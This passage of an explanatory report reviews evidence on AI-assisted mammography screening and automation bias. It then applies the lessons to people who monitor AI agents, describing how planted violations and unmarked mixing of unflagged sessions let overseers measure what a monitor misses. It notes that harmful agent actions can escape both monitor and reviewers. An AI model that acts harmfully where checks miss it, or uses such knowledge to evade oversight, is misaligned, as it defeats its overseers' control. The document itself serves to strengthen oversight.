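| Number of readings, with AI / without | 61,248 / 109,692 | Not compared |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women, with AI / without | 1.55 / 1.76 | Not in the 2025 results |

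*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the MASAI figures on detection and workload. Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings than those in the other group and found 338 cancers, compared with 262. The number of false alarms was nearly the same, at 772 and 765.

### What the Swedish trial missed

MASAI's main measure was the interval cancer rate, because finding more cancers doesn't prove that fewer went undetected. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results, published in January. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. The true difference could be from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance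 to accept up to 20% more, so the AI arrangement met their standard, but the trial doesn't establish that it reduces interval cancers.

The trial did find a difference in sensitivity:

with AI: 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%

without AI: 262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8%.

Most of this gain comes from the 76 extra cancers that radiologists found at screening, since there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have produced two groups with about the same number of cancers, yet doctors found 65 more in the AI group overall. Some of these would probably have appeared after the two-year follow-up, and finding them early may have helped. Others might never have caused harm, and chance may explain part of the difference. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were *in situ*, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue.

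At least one radiologist still read every woman's scan in MASAI, so the AI did not reduce reach (*s*). Its scores determined only which scans got a second reading. In the first 39,996 women of the AI group, Lång and colleagues found 136 cancers among the 490 scans with the highest scores, but only six among the 30,464 scans with scores of 1 to 7. Leaving those low-scoring scans unread would have cut the group's readings by about two thirds and missed 2.5% of the cancers found in the group.

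Radiologists were told to recall the 490 women with the highest scores, except for obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 189, of whom 136 had cancer.

MASAI tested triage, visible scores and marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also used one AI system, and the readers were mostly experienced radiologists at a single centre. Thresholds may need adjusting elsewhere. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers deployed Google's system at 12 British sites, the scores shifted enough to require recalibration. A larger trial at 30 sites in England began in November, according to The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

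### Alerts after the verdict

In PRAIM, radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and changed their verdict after 1,077 of them. This led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of the cancers found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the second radiologist might have caught some.

Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts. Some of those women may have had cancer, and only later follow-up can show how many. Radiologists also spent longer on scans in the safety net, a median of 99 seconds compared with 30 seconds on scans that had neither an alert nor a "normal" tag.

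The comparison between PRAIM's two groups is less reliable than the count of alerts. The "normal" tags were visible in the worklist, and some radiologists read the tagged scans in the AI software, then switched to their usual program for the rest. The usual program had better tools for difficult scans and made it easier to discuss them with colleagues. As a result, the comparison group had a larger share of suspicious scans. Before adjustment, the AI group's detection rate was 8% higher. After adjustment for the tags and for which radiologists read the scans, it was 17.6% higher (95% confidence interval, 5.7% to 30.8%), so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on the adjustment. Staff of Vara, the company that makes the software, co-wrote the study.

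### When the software is wrong

MASAI and PRAIM measured the average effect of software that was usually right. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues that EDPS also cites, tested what happens when the software is wrong. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion, with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms, a training set, were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. The suggestions for 12 of the next 40 mammograms were wrong.

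| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. However, the suggestions did not really come from an AI, and in the main set they were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. The experiment shows how strongly a visible rating can influence a radiologist, but not how often this happens in practice.

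Experience protected readers from AI errors more in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for bulging arteries in the brain, with and without AI. When the AI marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated 7 of 30 scans as unremarkable, down from 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable with or without AI.

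### Recording a verdict before seeing the machine's

Reviewers who record a verdict before seeing the machine's can compare the two, which should reduce anchoring. The main drawback is that they must review every case unaided. In support of this approach, Kunar found that people missed fewer cancers when they searched the image before seeing the machine's marks.

A randomised trial of doctors found no such advantage from answering first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 US doctors up to six written cases to diagnose. Doctors who saw an AI's analysis first averaged 85%, while those who answered first averaged 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the analysis. The three-point gap could easily be chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did about 9% better. Answering first took 57 seconds longer per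 case, which could also be chance.

The trial is a poor test of judging first as a safeguard, because the AI alone scored close to 90% and following it usually helped. Seeing the AI's analysis raised doctors' scores for the diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases but lowered them in 12. A better test would include many cases in which the AI is wrong.

In the trial, Everett and colleagues also found that an AI can anchor on a person's answer. They had told the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer. In a sample of cases where the doctor answered first, the AI's list still included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in comparable cases where the AI went first. Software could prevent this anchoring by withholding the doctor's answer until the AI has finished.

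Recording a verdict first doesn't eliminate anchoring in people either. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI. The AI generally improved their estimates, but the experts still moved towards its figure, and more so under time pressure. They always worked alone first, so the experiment can't show how much more they would have moved if they had seen the AI's figure first.

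### Hiding the first verdict from the second reviewer

Two reviewers catch more errors than one only if they don't repeat each other's mistakes. In a blind second review, the second reviewer doesn't see the first verdict, so that the two judgments stay independent. This requires a full second review of each case and leaves more disagreements for someone to settle.

The largest study, *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021), is an observational analysis of scans from 1.1 million women in England. When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that verdict and 69.8% if they couldn't. When the first reader cleared her, the second reader recalled her about 2.3% of the time either way. Hiding the first verdict therefore seems to do more to stop second readers from repeating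 false alarms than from repeating misses.

Screening centres recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded, with no clear change in the number of cancers found. But first readers also recalled fewer women in those cases, which blinding the second reader can't have caused. Differences between centres probably explain part of the result.

Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch study in which blinding did reduce misses. Sensitivity was 83% with blind double reading and 76% without it, though more healthy women had biopsies under blind reading. That seven-point gap is as large as the one between MASAI's two groups, and MASAI's comparison group used double reading without blinding. Hiding one radiologist's verdict from the other might therefore provide some of the AI's advantage on its own. But the Dutch programme did not send disagreements to arbitration, so the same gain might not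 appear in Sweden.

A second reading adds considerable work. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, first readers found 616 cancers in 99,013 mammograms, and blind second readers found another 82. For each extra cancer, the second readers read about 1,200 mammograms and raised more than six false alarms. Triage saves much of this work by reserving second readings for high-risk scans. A second reading doesn't help when both readers make the same mistake. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* makes this point about arbitration, which can correct an AI's errors only if the human readers don't share them.

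Hiding who gave the first verdict is a separate choice. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists check annotations from either an AI or another radiologist. The radiologists knew the source for a randomly chosen half of the cases. They corrected 19.1% of first-reader errors when they knew the source and 13.6% when they didn't. They were also about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI as one from a person, mostly by removing the AI's false alarms. The Greek teachers did the opposite with harsh scores, so people may defer less to a machine in their own specialty. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI went first, because it raised many more false alarms than the radiologists did.

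### Planting known violations

Airport screening software adds fictitious weapons to X-ray images and shows screeners whether they spotted each one. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that screeners almost never get such feedback on real threats. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who miss too many planted images to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

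Planting test cases reduces the misses that occur because real targets are rare. The evidence for this is good in laboratory searches but weaker for daily work. The value of planting depends on whether the planted cases look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images from a European airport where screeners caught 88% of such images. After correcting for how they had sampled the images, they found that 34% looked unrealistic. For example, a gun might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe or lie where no terrorist would hide it. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a bag.

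Unrealistic images can make screeners look better than they are. If screeners caught every unrealistic image, their hit rate on the others would be (88 − 34) ÷ 66, or about 82%, and it could be lower still on real threats.

An overseer of AI agents would have to write convincing violations and make sure that nobody acts on them as if they were real. These planted violations also use up reviews. If 50 of 500 cases are planted and reviewers catch 40, the overseer can estimate that reviewers recognise 80% of the violations they see, with a 95% confidence interval from about 66% to 90%. In a queue drawn at random from the worked example's actions, the 50 planted violations would outnumber the real ones by about 100 to one, so reviewers might learn to recognise the style of whoever wrote the planted ones.

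### Mixing in unflagged cases without marking them

Overseers can estimate how much a monitor misses by having people review cases it did not flag. If these cases arrive in a separate pile, or with a label such as "no concerns", reviewers will expect to find nothing. They may then overlook the same violations as the monitor, and the overseer will conclude that the monitor misses very little.

Consider again the 1,000 agent sessions of which a monitor rates 100 as risky. Thirty of those are violations, as are 18 of the other 900, so the monitor's true sensitivity is 30 ÷ 48 = 62.5%. Reviewers open 50 sessions from each group. Suppose they recognise 90% of the violations in flagged sessions, but only 50% in sessions they know to be unflagged. After weighting, they would on average estimate 27 flagged violations and 9 unflagged ones:

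estimated sensitivity = 27 ÷ (27 + 9) = 75%.

If nothing shows which sessions the monitor flagged, and reviewers recognise 90% in both groups, the estimate becomes

(0.9 × 30) ÷ (0.9 × 30 + 0.9 × 18) = 62.5%.

The share of violations that reviewers recognize cancels out of the sensitivity calculation, so the sensitivity is right even if the overseer doesn't know that share. The estimated number of violations is still too low, but the overseer can correct it using planted cases. If reviewers catch 90% of the planted cases, dividing the estimate of 43.2 by 0.9 gives the true total of 48.

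Mixing flagged and unflagged sessions also helps reviewers stay alert when they read the unflagged ones. In separate piles, 30% of the flagged sessions and 2% of the others are violations. In the mixed queue the share is 16%, and reviewers can't tell which sessions to read less carefully. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. But violations are rarer in the mixed queue than among flagged sessions alone, so reviewers could become slightly worse at recognising violations in flagged sessions.

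PRAIM gives some indirect evidence that visible tags matter. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans tagged as normal, or 0.13 per 1,000. The comparison group found 25 among 107,164 scans that the AI also rated as normal, or 0.23 per 1,000. This difference is close to what chance could produce, and radiologists chose which scans to read with the AI software. Those in the AI group also recalled slightly more of the women with normal tags, so they weren't simply accepting the tags. A proper test would randomly hide the tags.

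MASAI's researchers deliberately showed radiologists the AI's risk scores, expecting them to raise fewer false alarms on low-risk scans and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. This can improve decisions when the scores are accurate, but it also makes radiologists more likely to miss the same cancers as the AI. The researchers could detect such shared misses because doctors later diagnosed many of them as interval cancers. People who oversee AI agents often have no comparable way to find shared misses, because a harmful action that both the monitor and the reviewers miss may never be discovered.

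The main drawback of a mixed queue is that fewer reviews go to the most suspicious cases. In the example, mixing nearly halves the number of violations that reviewers see. An overseer could set aside a much smaller share of reviews for unflagged cases and add up the results over many weeks.

Hiding the flags also removes help that reviewers may need, such as a monitor's note about which part of a long transcript looks suspicious. Software could attach a neutral summary in the same format to every case and reveal the monitor's verdict only after the reviewer has recorded their own. As in PRAIM, the reviewer could then look again at any flagged case they had called harmless. The overseer would need to measure the monitor's misses from the first verdicts, because only flagged cases would get a second look.
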